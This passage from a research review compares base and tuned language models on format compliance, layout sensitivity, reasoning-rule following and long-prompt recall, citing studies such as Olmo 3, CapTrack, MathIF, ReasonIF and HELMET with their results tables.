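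The "avoidance" category covers refusals, admissions of ignorance and any other output that doesn't amount to an answer. Base models' avoidance was mostly of this last kind, such as a continuation that drifted off the question, rather than caution. Some tuned models said more often that they didn't know, but this increase was inconsistent and much smaller than the amount of avoidance that tuning had removed. Avoidance also didn't rise with difficulty as errors did, so even the tuned models didn't reliably decline questions beyond their ability.

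The fall in avoidance improved format compliance because more responses contained actual answers, but it can also make errors harder to catch. A program can reject output that contains no answer, but it can't detect a wrong city name in the right form. People often missed such errors too. In a separate survey, participants judged whether model outputs were correct. They accepted few enough wrong answers for the researchers to call the task safe only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams.

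The comparison somewhat favoured tuned models, because most of the prompts were requests and questions without solved examples, and base models handle such prompts badly. The models are also old, with none newer than 2023. The researchers left out models that use external tools or elaborate reasoning techniques, which they say may behave differently.

### A base model shown good conversations

A fairer test shows the base model what a good reply looks like. Lin and colleagues did this with their prompt of fixed instructions and three examples, which is about 1,000 tokens long. The example answers start by engaging with the request, often give a numbered list of detailed points, and end with a friendly summary. With this prompt, the base version of Mistral 7B narrowly outscored its tuned version, 4.63 to 4.44 on a five-point scale, but the base version of Llama 2 7B scored 4.33 against 4.47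 for its tuned version. GPT-4 gave most of the ratings.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried the same prompt on more models. They used MT-Bench, in which a judge model gives scores out of 10 for the answers to a question and a follow-up:

| Model | Base with examples, first answer | Tuned, first answer | Base with examples, follow-up | Tuned, follow-up |
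|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

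The base model scored higher than the tuned model on the first answer in only two of the nine pairs, both of which Lin and colleagues had tested, and it scored lower on the follow-up in all nine. The results for the largest Llama models suggest that tuning itself had improved. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the base model's first-answer score rose by 0.10, while the tuned model's rose by 1.59.

The examples also explain less of the base model's performance than they first seem to. Lin and colleagues had used sampling settings that always take the most probable token and penalise repetition. With those settings and no examples, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first answer, compared with 7.00 with the examples. Other settings could lower the base model's score badly, while the tuned model scored about the same under all of them, so tuning also made the model more reliable across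 sampling settings.

Zhao and colleagues gave the base models more high-quality examples, which improved first answers up to about 30 examples and then stopped helping. Answers to follow-up questions got worse, probably because none of the examples contained a follow-up. Extending the three original examples to include follow-ups raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned model's 7.73. On first answers, the researchers came closest to the tuned model by searching for three extra examples that worked especially well. These raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 6.95 to 7.81, against 8.27 for the tuned version, but the researchers had chosen them by their effect on the same test.

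MT-Bench mostly measures the general quality of answers, so it could miss an advantage in obeying exact rules. But on IFEval, Huang and colleagues found that the three-example prompt made the smaller base models worse. Under strict scoring, the share of prompts on which Llama 2 7B followed every rule fell from 17.9% to 14.2%, and the share for the 13B model fell from 19.0% to 17.6%. The 70B model improved by about one percentage point, to 22.2%, which was still far below the chat version's 36.4%.

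One likely reason is that base models copy the style of the examples. Zhao and colleagues found that Mistral 7B v0.2 did almost as well when the prompt contained the example answers without the questions. When they paired the questions with answers from unrelated categories, written in styles that didn't suit the questions, its score dropped from 6.99 to 4.13. A model that imitates long, friendly answers with numbered lists will often break a rule that calls for a short or plain answer. Examples that follow the requested rule should be more useful.

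### Colons, spaces and capital letters

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout of few-shot prompts, such as the punctuation after a label, spacing, capitalization and numbering style. They kept the task, the wording, and the examples and their order the same, and measured the spread, or the gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst layouts.

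With ten random layouts for each of 53 tasks, the median spread in accuracy was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76, for Llama 2 13B. When Llama 2 7B had to say what kind of stereotype a passage expressed, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. In another task, relabelling two sentences from "I" and "II" to "A" and "B" raised accuracy from 36.0% to 61.4%. Most results came from ranking the valid answers by probability, so chatty output can't explain them.

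The 76-point figure comes from a base model, though people often cite it as a weakness of language models in general. The study's only exact pair was Falcon 7B and its tuned version. The tuned version still had large spreads, so tuning doesn't cure the problem, but this result doesn't show that tuning causes it. GPT-3.5, a tuned model, had a median spread of 6.4 points across 320 layouts and a maximum of 56. In a similar search, the Llama 2 70B base model had a median of 17.1 and a maximum of 88. The difference can't be attributed to tuning because the two models differ in too many other ways, including how the researchers scored them.

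A layout that suits one model may not suit another, which also matters when comparing base and tuned models. When Sclar and colleagues changed the layout, the ranking of Llama 2 13B and 70B reversed by at least 2 points in about 14% of cases. A small lead for a base or tuned model on a single layout is therefore weak evidence that it is better, and Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores across layouts instead.

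### Answering with a single symbol

Perhaps the simplest format rule is to answer a multiple-choice question with only the label of the right option. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (Lim and Lim, 2026) tested 20 tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on this rule. It labelled the same options with letters, numbers or Roman numerals, and accepted only exact matches. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, average accuracy was 63.1% with numbers, 42.2% with letters and 32.6% with Roman numerals. Llama 3.1 70B scored 80.6%, 47.5% and 8.4% respectively.

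Most of the drop must come from the form of the models' answers, because they still had the knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, 98.8% of responses were valid labels when the prompt asked for a number, but only 51.2% were when it asked for a letter. Many models gave a number anyway. For Llama 3.1 8B, 15% of responses were valid letters, and 91% were valid letters or numbers. Unfamiliarity with letter labels can't explain this, because multiple-choice tests usually use them.

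Exact matching probably exaggerates the failure in some cases. The larger Phi-3 model scored 63.6% on MMLU with numbers and 0% with letters, though random guessing would give 25%. This suggests a fixed habit, such as adding a full stop or repeating the option's text after the letter. That still breaks the rule, but a program with slightly looser matching could read the answer. Some of the published MMLU-Pro figures also contradict each other. Llama 3.3 70B supposedly answered 53.1% of questions correctly with Roman numerals, although only 16.5% of its responses were valid Roman numerals.

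Lim and Lim tested five models in both base and tuned versions, none of them affected by that contradiction. The table shows how many points tuning added to accuracy on MMLU-Pro, first with the instruction alone and then with three solved examples that used the requested labels:

| Model | Letters | Numbers | Roman | Letters, three examples | Numbers, three examples | Roman, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
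| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | +0.7 | +0.8 | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.0 | +4.8 | +0.3 | +2.2 | +8.0 | +1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | +13.9 | +1.0 | +30.3 | +27.0 | +0.7 | +16.6 |
| Llama 8B | +4.6 | +8.1 | +2.0 | +13.6 | −9.2 | +10.0 |
| Mistral 7B | +8.0 | −0.1 | +6.8 | −1.3 | −1.6 | −0.6 |

Averaged over the three kinds of label, the tuned version did better in nine of the ten comparisons. This holds even when the prompt included examples of the exact form, which Lin and colleagues' three-example prompt did not. The exception is Mistral 7B, whose base version moved slightly ahead once it had examples.

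Tuning was less reliable at making models treat the labels alike. The gap between the best and worst label shrank in only five of ten comparisons. With the instruction alone, it fell from about 33 points to 8 in Qwen 2.5 14B. In Llama 8B it grew by 6 points because tuning helped most with numbers. Lim and Lim infer that the preference for certain labels starts in the base models and that tuning doesn't reliably override it.

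## What do supervised tuning, preference tuning and reasoning training each do to format compliance?

Supervised tuning, preference tuning and reasoning training can each raise or lower format compliance, depending mostly on whether the training data or rewards include format rules. The method has more influence on the size of the change and how much it disturbs other abilities.

Comparing a base model with its tuned version can't show what each stage did to format compliance, because the difference combines the effects of all the stages. Suppose a model follows 20% of rules before tuning and 70% after. SFT might have raised the figure to 75%, DPO lowered it to 60% and reinforcement learning brought it back to 70%, or reinforcement learning might have produced the whole gain. The stages also interact. In Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues got larger gains from reinforcement learning after DPO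 than directly after SFT.

To trace a change in format compliance to one training stage, researchers need to test checkpoints from before and after that stage with the same prompts and scoring. This comparison still measures the combined effect of the stage's method and data. To separate the two, researchers need further experiments that change only the method or only the data.

### Olmo 3 after each stage

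Ettinger and colleagues published scores for the "Think" models of Olmo 3 after each stage of tuning. They removed the reasoning before scoring, so the rules applied only to the final answer. They later extended the 32-billion-parameter model's reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

| Model and test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | After longer reinforcement learning |
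|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | – |
| 7B, IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 | – |
| 32B, IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| 32B, IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |

DPO lowered all four scores, and reinforcement learning more than made up for it. The drops are small but probably real, because IFEval scores for the same model typically vary by only about 0.9 points between runs.

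The training data are a likely explanation. For SFT, the developers generated responses to prompts containing rules and used a program to keep only the responses that followed the rules. These made up about 16% of the 7B model's SFT examples. For DPO, they paired a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and always treated the larger model's response as better. They describe filtering the preferred responses only for topic and mentions of other developers' models, so some preferred responses may have broken a rule that the rejected one followed.

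During reinforcement learning, 29% of the prompts contained one to five format rules, and the model earned a reward on these prompts only if its response followed every rule. Some of the rules came from IFEval itself, so part of the gain on that test comes from direct practice. The other rules came from IFBench's training rules, which are separate from the ones it tests. The 32B model's rise on IFBench from 34.4 to 68.1 therefore shows that practice on some rules can help a model follow others.

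In the 32B model, DPO raised the AlpacaEval score, a judge model's rating of chat quality, from 69.1 to 78.6 but made responses slightly less compliant with instructions. The longer reinforcement learning then improved compliance, but the AlpacaEval score had fallen back to 69.1 by the end. The 7B model didn't show this trade-off, as its AlpacaEval score rose slightly in the last stage.

These results can't show how SFT changed the base model, because the published comparison starts after SFT. They also can't show how few-shot performance changed, because the developers ran all their post-training tests without solved examples. The checkpoints are public, so other researchers could measure both.

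### Tuning a finished model further

Companies often take a released assistant and tune it again for their own field. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, did this with seven tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using legal and medical data. The models had between 4 and 80 billion parameters. The researchers tested them on 28 benchmarks before and after, and sorted the results into three groups:

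- what a model can do when prompted well, such as recalling facts and solving problems
- what it does by default, such as how long its answers are and how often it uses bullet points
- how reliably it carries out instructions, including format rules and the use of software tools.

They reported each change as a percentage of the starting score, so a 10% fall takes a score of 80 to 72.

SFT caused the most drift in all three groups. After SFT on the legal data, instruction following fell by 13.5% in the Llama models, 2.9% in Gemma and 2.1% in Qwen. To test output format, the researchers had the models answer exam and mathematics questions in a fixed structure. The share of answers a program could read fell by 9.2% in Llama and by less than 5% in the other two families. The models mostly still followed simple rules about punctuation, capital letters or language.

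DPO alone did less damage than SFT, and it repaired some of the damage when it followed SFT. In the Llama models, it reduced the loss in instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7%.

SFT changed the models' default style much more than their compliance with instructions. It cut measured verbosity by 36% in Llama and 39% in Gemma, and the use of features such as bullets, tables and emojis by over 40% in both. CapTrack counts these changes as forgetting, although someone who wants short, unformatted answers might welcome them.

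Drift of this kind may not show up in standard test scores. After further training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% higher on IFEval, both standard tests. But its multilingual robustness, which covers tasks such as solving mathematics problems in other languages, fell by 16.4%.

Thede and colleagues checked whether the data explained the gap between SFT and DPO by repeating the comparison with the same amount of data, mix of fields and training settings. The average loss was 12.66% with SFT and 2.71% with DPO. The data still couldn't be identical, since SFT learns from single responses and DPO from pairs of them.

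The two loss functions suggest why SFT changes more. SFT minimises the loss on every token of the training response. It keeps pushing until the model is nearly certain of the exact wording, including choices of length and layout that have nothing to do with law. The DPO loss for a preferred response *y*⁺ and a rejected response *y*⁻ is

$$-\ln\sigma(\beta h),\qquad h=\ln\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)},$$

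where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). The size of each update is proportional to σ(−β*h*). If training starts from the reference model, *h* is zero and this factor is 0.5. With β at 0.1, the factor falls to about 0.05 once *h* reaches 30, which for two 150-token responses takes an average change of only 0.1 per token in the log probabilities. DPO therefore loses interest in a pair once the model clearly separates the two responses, long before it would write the preferred one word for word.

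The choice of reference model may also explain the recovery after SFT. Thede and colleagues used the original released model as the reference for DPO. Because the ideal result of DPO is a reweighted version of its reference, running it after SFT could pull the model back towards its original behaviour.

All seven models were already tuned, so CapTrack measures the effect of further tuning, not of turning a base model into an assistant. Training on 60,000 new examples can overwrite some of what a released model has learned about obeying format rules. A base model has much less of this skill to lose. Thede and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the medium-sized models. On average it caused about as little drift as DPO, but in some models it reduced how reliably they carried out instructions more than DPO did.

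### Reasoning training aimed at mathematics

Reasoning training usually includes no reward for following the user's format rules. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, built a test called MathIF to measure how this affects compliance. It has 420 mathematics problems, from school to competition level, each with one to three rules that a program can check, such as answering in lowercase letters or ending with a particular phrase. The best of the 23 released reasoning models tested, Qwen3-14B, followed every rule on only 50.7% of prompts.

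To isolate the effect of training, Fu and colleagues started from four Qwen2.5 base models, two of them specialised in mathematics. They applied SFT on 18,000 worked solutions, SFT followed by reinforcement learning, or reinforcement learning alone. In a fourth version, reinforcement learning alone came with a small extra "format reward". This reward was for using the special markers around the reasoning, not for following the user's rules. Each cell below gives the percentage of MathIF prompts on which the model followed every rule, then its average score on mathematics tests:

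| Base model | Before | SFT | SFT, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning alone | With format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10.0 / 1.2 | 7.9 / 4.2 | 7.9 / 12.5 | 9.5 / 14.6 | 11.0 / 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.0 / 13.6 | 7.9 / 23.1 | 7.6 / 32.8 | 10.5 / 28.4 | 14.5 / 24.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 9.3 / 18.9 | 7.9 / 14.4 | 7.1 / 24.7 | 8.3 / 24.9 | 7.6 / 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 9.8 / 20.7 | 8.1 / 29.1 | 8.6 / 40.7 | 7.9 / 32.6 | 7.9 / 32.7 |

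Without the format reward, compliance fell in all 12 cases, while math performance improved in all but one. The clearest drop was in the general 7B model, which followed every rule on 67 prompts before training and 33 after SFT. In the other three models, each drop was fewer than ten prompts and could easily be chance on its own. The base models also scored so low that some of their successes may have been accidental, which makes these results a weak guide to how much compliance a capable assistant would lose.

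The format reward seems to have raised the general 7B model's compliance from 10.5% to 14.5% and lowered its mathematics score by 3.6 points. It made no useful difference to the two mathematics models. Because it rewarded only the use of reasoning markers, we can infer little from these results about the effect of rewarding a model for obeying the user.

Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning contributes to the problem because it puts more text between the rule and the answer. They tested this by repeating the rule at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B then followed every rule on 59.3% of prompts, up from 43.8%, but its share of correct solutions fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The model could evidently follow many of the rules it had been breaking. If distance is the cause, reasoning training might also make models worse at recalling the start of a long prompt.

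Capping response length during further reinforcement learning produced results that pointed the same way, but less clearly. A small reasoning model trained with a limit of about 1,000 tokens followed every rule on 19.1% of prompts, compared with 14.3% when the limit was about 8,000. That difference is 20 prompts, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The longer limit raised the model's mathematics score from 28.7 to 39.8.

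### Rules for the reasoning itself

A user may also want to control the reasoning, for example to read it in French or to have a program check it. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave six open reasoning models 300 questions, each with a rule such as "use only capital letters" or "use no commas". The models obeyed 15.6% of the time on average when the rule applied to their reasoning, compared with 57.3% when it applied to an explanation in the main response. No model ever wrote its reasoning in JSON or entirely in capitals when told to.

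Kwon and colleagues suggest that this happens because developers reward correct answers on a large scale but give little attention to the reasoning that leads to them. Comparing the reasoning with the response is a little uneven, since a model can plan a compliant response in its reasoning but has no earlier stage in which to plan the reasoning itself. But the same weights produced both, so the failure isn't a general inability to write in capitals or JSON.

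Training on the missing skill, following the rules while reasoning, improved compliance but lowered accuracy. Kwon and colleagues rewrote reasoning from GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, to obey the rules, and used 238 examples for SFT. Compliance in the reasoning rose from 11% to 27%, while accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%. With more training, compliance rose to 44% and accuracy fell to 68%.

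Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of teaching these same six rules to Qwen3-32B in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*. Their own method finds the first place where the model's reasoning breaks the rule. An editor, either a simple program or GPT-5, replaces as little text as possible, usually one or two tokens. The model then continues from the corrected text, and the process repeats until the reasoning complies. Only the corrected tokens are used as training targets. The "fixed" version makes all the edits before training, while the "fresh" version makes new ones as the model changes.

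| Training | Six trained rules | Three new rules | Olympiad mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 2 | 61 |
| SFT on the whole edited reasoning | 40 | 5 | 61 |
| SFT on GPT-5's responses | 92 | 63 | 43 |
| Reinforcement learning | 64 | 30 | 60 |
| Edits only, fixed | 87 | 68 | 57 |
| Edits only, fresh | 97 | 34 | 59 |

The first two columns of figures show how often the reasoning obeyed the rule, and the last shows accuracy on 400 problems without any rule. All figures are percentages. With the same target, compliance on the trained rules ranged from 40% to 97% depending on the method.

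SFT on the whole edited reasoning and the fixed version of edit training used the same text. But if only 10 tokens in a 1,000-token passage are corrections, 99% of SFT's targets are tokens the model had already written. The edit methods also included a penalty for drifting from the original model. The fixed version still beat SFT when Yakovleva and colleagues removed this penalty. SFT on GPT-5's responses taught the model the rules well but lowered its mathematics score by 18 points, perhaps because it had to copy another model's way of reasoning.

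Reinforcement learning failed completely on one rule, with compliance for JSON staying at zero. The type of reinforcement learning they used, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same prompt. In the version used for Olmo 3, the training signal for attempt *i* is

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}r_j,$$

where *r* is the reward and *G* the number of attempts. If every attempt fails, every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing. Suppose it complies 1% of the time and makes eight attempts. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%, so more than nine prompts in ten provide no signal. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a format the model sometimes produces, but it struggles to teach one the model never tries. SFT can supply examples of that format directly.

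### Training aimed at instructions

Changing only the SFT data moved a model's IFEval score by more than 40 points in experiments by Ettinger and colleagues. While developing Olmo 3, they applied SFT to an earlier OLMo 2 checkpoint with different mixtures of data. With 100,000 reasoning examples, the model scored 35.7. Adding prompts with format rules raised this to 70.4, while adding safety data raised it only to 40.9. Replacing the code examples in the original mixture with others lowered it to between 26.6 and 29.4. Adding the prompts with format rules left mathematics almost unchanged and improved the MMLU score, but one coding score fell by about 10 points.

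Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ImpRIF*, challenge the idea that reasoning training must make models worse at following instructions. They trained Qwen3 models to reason about the instructions themselves, using prompts whose rules are partly implicit. One prompt might ask for three paragraphs if Australia's capital has more letters than Peru's, and two otherwise. The model has to compare the lengths of "Canberra" and "Lima" to determine how many paragraphs to write. The SFT examples showed this reasoning step by step, and the reinforcement learning rewarded both following the rules and reasoning soundly about them.

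These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter model on five outside tests of complex instructions, in per cent:

| Test | Before | SFT | Reinforcement learning alone | SFT, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SysBench | 73.7 | 83.6 | 78.8 | 86.0 |
| MultiChallenge | 44.2 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 57.8 |
| MedMT | 41.8 | 51.6 | 44.8 | 55.8 |
| ComplexBench | 82.0 | 84.1 | 83.4 | 85.2 |
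| FollowBench | 71.6 | 78.7 | 71.7 | 79.0 |

SFT improved all five scores, although it did the most damage of any method in CapTrack. Reinforcement learning alone helped much less, and Yang and colleagues suggest that without SFT the model rarely produced good reasoning to reinforce. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models also improved on all five tests after both stages. Mathematics scores rose too, so reasoning and instruction following can improve together. But all the Qwen3 models were already tuned, and the tests cover instructions in ordinary conversations more than odd output formats.

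The effect of preference tuning also depends on its target. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), Bhandari, Fay and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for one goal and then another. They measured the share of response pairs on which training had strengthened the model's preference for the better response, so 50% means no overall change. On one dataset, the share for helpfulness was 66.1% after helpfulness training and fell to 55.4% after later harmlessness training. On another dataset, harmlessness training came first, and the share for harmlessness stayed at about 96% after helpfulness training. The study didn't test format rules, but it shows that DPO can weaken what a model learned earlier or leave it largely intact.

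Whether format compliance rises or falls seems to depend more on what the model is trained to do than on the training method. SFT and reinforcement learning both lowered compliance when Fu and colleagues trained only for mathematics, and both raised it when Yakovleva and colleagues trained for the rules being tested. When training does target those rules, the method can still affect whether a model learns a rule at all, as the JSON result shows, and how much other ability it loses.

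A well-chosen training target may still help only with the kinds of rule it covers. Yakovleva and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B to draft a response, check it against the prompt's rule and revise it if necessary. The training covered three kinds of rule from IFEval. On prompts with a single rule of those kinds, compliance rose from 85% to 96% when the model used the procedure. On other kinds, compliance went from 93% to 91%, a difference small enough to be chance. The weak step was detecting mistakes, since the model flagged and revised only 18% of the drafts that broke a rule, but 62% of those revisions succeeded.

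## Do tuned models handle long prompts worse?

In the main direct comparison, tuned Llama models had higher average scores than their base versions on prompts of about 130,000 tokens, even though most tuning examples are short. However, small tuned models were often worse at finding specific items in long prompts, and SFT on reasoning traces badly damaged this ability in some models.

Long tuning examples are rare, according to Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023) in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, because writing and judging responses to long legal or scientific documents is expensive and can take specialist knowledge, and most open tuning datasets consist mainly of short examples. A model may therefore learn in pretraining to use information from tens of thousands of tokens back, then be tuned on examples where everything relevant is nearby. That tuning gives it no practice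 at using distant information, and changes to the shared weights could damage its ability to do so.

### How researchers test long prompts

In the simplest test, the model must retrieve a fact placed in a long stretch of irrelevant text. The irrelevant text can be a repeated phrase or real essays, and the fact can be a number or a long random string. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that most models scored either nearly perfectly or close to zero on the original version of this test, and that the scores only weakly predicted performance on realistic tasks.

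HELMET is a broader benchmark that includes harder versions of the planted-fact test, along with summarising, ranking passages by relevance, answering questions about novels or retrieved passages, writing answers with citations, and learning to label text from very many examples. Yen and colleagues set each prompt's length between 8K and 128K tokens, where K means 1,024. They lengthen prompts that contain retrieved passages by adding others that a search program ranks as relevant but that don't contain the answer. These added passages are more distracting than random text.

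As with shorter prompts, base models need solved examples to show them the expected answer format, so most HELMET prompts include two. For tasks about long documents, a placeholder replaces each example's document, which keeps the examples short.

Including solved examples in the prompt can change which model scores higher. In one recall task, the model must find the value that goes with a given key in a long list of random keys and values. At 128K tokens without examples, the Llama 3.1 8B base model got 77.3% right and its tuned version got 96.0%. With two examples, the base model got 98.0% and the tuned version got 95.7%. Testing only without examples would therefore make tuning appear to improve recall by about 19 points, although the base model can match that gain after seeing two examples.

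The prompt's wording and the grading method also affect which model scores higher. On multiple-choice questions about novels, the tuned Llama 3.1 8B beat its base version by 67.2% to 56.8% under an older benchmark, ∞Bench. With HELMET's prompts and answer-reading program, the base model led by 54.0% to 49.0%, and in a repeat with three runs the two were about level.

### Base and tuned models at 128K tokens

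Yen and colleagues conclude that tuning generally improves performance across all tasks. These are the average HELMET scores at 128K:

| Llama model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 1B | 21.2 | 24.6 |
| 3.2 3B | 31.9 | 36.9 |
| 3.1 8B | 35.6 | 47.0 |
| 3.1 70B | 41.3 | 49.3 |

The tuned 8B model beat the 70B base model on average and on most tasks, so tuning helped more than a nearly ninefold increase in size.

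The smaller models fit the conclusion less well. Yen and colleagues ran five tasks three times each to study the effect of solved examples. With two examples in the prompt, the average scores were:

| Task | 1B base | 1B tuned | 3B base | 3B tuned | 8B base | 8B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the value for a key | 34.3 | 9.3 | 54.0 | 36.7 | 98.0 | 95.7 |
| Questions on retrieved passages | 23.2 | 22.9 | 42.3 | 42.8 | 44.9 | 48.9 |
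| Ranking passages | 4.8 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 0.9 | 7.5 | 13.8 |
| Novels, multiple choice | 22.7 | 16.3 | 40.7 | 40.0 | 53.3 | 52.0 |
| Novels, written answers | 18.9 | 12.7 | 31.6 | 19.7 | 36.6 | 37.9 |

The base model scored higher in 11 of the 15 comparisons. Several of those leads were smaller than the variation between runs, but the 1B base model was clearly ahead on four tasks and the 3B base model on three. At 8B, the only large gap was on ranking passages, where the tuned model scored higher.

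The small tuned models still had higher averages, so they must have outscored the base models on other tasks. Summarization is probably one of them, because HELMET's judge model gives zero to any incoherent or repetitive summary, and base models often produce such text. If so, the higher averages partly reflect better writing rather than better use of a long input.

A lead at 128K also doesn't show how tuning changes the effect of length. Suppose a tuned model leads its base version by 20 points at 8K and by 10 at 128K. It scores higher at both lengths, but its score drops 10 points more than the base version's as the prompt grows. Measuring that difference requires scores for both versions at several lengths.

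### Short examples, long examples and ordinary text

The Llama 3 results don't show that short tuning examples are harmless, because the developers also created artificial long ones, such as questions about long documents. Xiong and colleagues tested short examples more directly with Llama 2 Long. They continued Llama 2's pretraining on another 400 billion tokens, arranged in sequences of 16,384 or 32,768 tokens, and then compared several tuning mixtures:

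| Model and tuning data | Qasper | NarrativeQA | QuALITY | SummScreenFD | QMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 Chat | 12.2 | 9.1 | 56.7 | 10.5 | 14.4 |
| Long model, short chat data | 22.3 | 13.2 | 71.4 | 14.8 | 16.9 |
| Short chat data and pretraining text | 23.7 | 16.6 | 76.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 |
| Short chat data and long questions, loss on answers only | 35.7 | 22.3 | 59.3 | 12.2 | 13.4 |
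| Short chat data and long questions, loss on documents too | 38.9 | 23.3 | 77.3 | 14.5 | 18.5 |

The first three datasets test question answering on scientific papers, books and film scripts, and long articles and stories. The last two test summarization of television episodes and meetings. Tuning on short chat data alone produced a model far better than the original Llama 2 Chat, though much of that gain must come from the extra pretraining. Mixing in pretraining text raised every score, including from 71.4 to 76.2 on QuALITY. Xiong and colleagues added this text to stop the model from forgetting its long-input pretraining, and the gains suggest that short chat data had caused some forgetting. But the table doesn't include an untuned model, so we can't tell from it whether tuning did any net harm.

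Adding long examples to the fine-tuning data didn't always help. Xiong and colleagues had Llama 2 Chat write questions and answers about passages from long documents, then trained on them with the whole document in the prompt. When only the answers counted towards the loss, as is usual in supervised fine-tuning, the QuALITY score fell to 59.3 and both summary scores dropped below those of the long-context model tuned on short chat data alone. With a 50-token answer to a question about a 10,000-token document, 99.5% of the tokens provide no training signal. Counting the document's tokens in the loss as well made training more stable and raised the QuALITY score to 77.3.

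In *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024), Gao, Wettig and colleagues also tuned a model on short data, after further pretraining it on long documents. The model, ProLong, had a slightly higher average score on the HELMET benchmark at 128K tokens than the tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Tuning on short data can evidently produce a model that handles long inputs well if pretraining has already built that ability.

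Short data work less well when a model must handle prompts longer than any in its pretraining. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrap Your Own Context Length*, extended Llama 3 models from 128K tokens to about a million. They first changed how the model encodes each token's position, and then trained it on different mixtures. They measured the results with RULER, a set of 13 artificial tasks that includes planted-fact tests:

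| Training after the position change | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 61.2 | 58.8 | 56.1 | 50.6 | 48.1 |
| Short instructions only | 83.0 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 55.0 | 48.9 | 46.6 |
| Short instructions and long documents | 84.9 | 79.9 | 78.2 | 77.3 | 72.1 | 63.5 |
| The same, plus artificial long instructions | 89.5 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 79.7 | 78.2 | 69.6 |

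The short instruction examples were at most about 4,000 tokens long. They raised the score by 12 points at 32K tokens but by only about 2 points at 128K, and they lowered it by 1 to 2 points beyond that. Losses this small could be chance, so the pattern is better evidence that the benefit of short examples fades as prompts get longer than that the examples do harm.

Adding ordinary long documents helped much more. At 256K, it closed 22 points of the 25-point gap between short instructions alone and the full mixture, even though the documents contained no requests or replies. Together with the Llama 2 Long results, this suggests that a developer can protect long-input ability during tuning without writing many long conversations.

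### Reasoning training and long-range recall

Fu and colleagues suspected that long reasoning weakens compliance by putting more text between a rule and the answer. In *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on such reasoning also weakens recall over long distances. They mainly studied hybrid-attention models. In most language models, every layer uses full attention, which compares each token directly with all earlier ones, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the comparisons. A hybrid model keeps full attention in only a few layers, while the others compress the earlier text into a fixed-size summary. Recalling an exact detail from far back therefore depends heavily on the few full-attention layers.

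The researchers applied SFT on worked mathematics solutions to the HypeNet family of hybrid models. In a separate experiment, they tuned two of the same models on Tulu 3's ordinary instruction data. These are the shares of planted facts that the models recalled from 256K tokens of essays:

| Model and planted fact | Before | After reasoning SFT | After Tulu 3 SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypeNet-5B, number | 93.4 | 83.6 | 93.6 |
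| HypeNet-5B, random string | 75.2 | 65.4 | 83.8 |
| HypeNet-9B, number | 67.2 | 9.4 | 78.4 |
| HypeNet-9B, random string | 52.0 | 22.8 | 86.8 |

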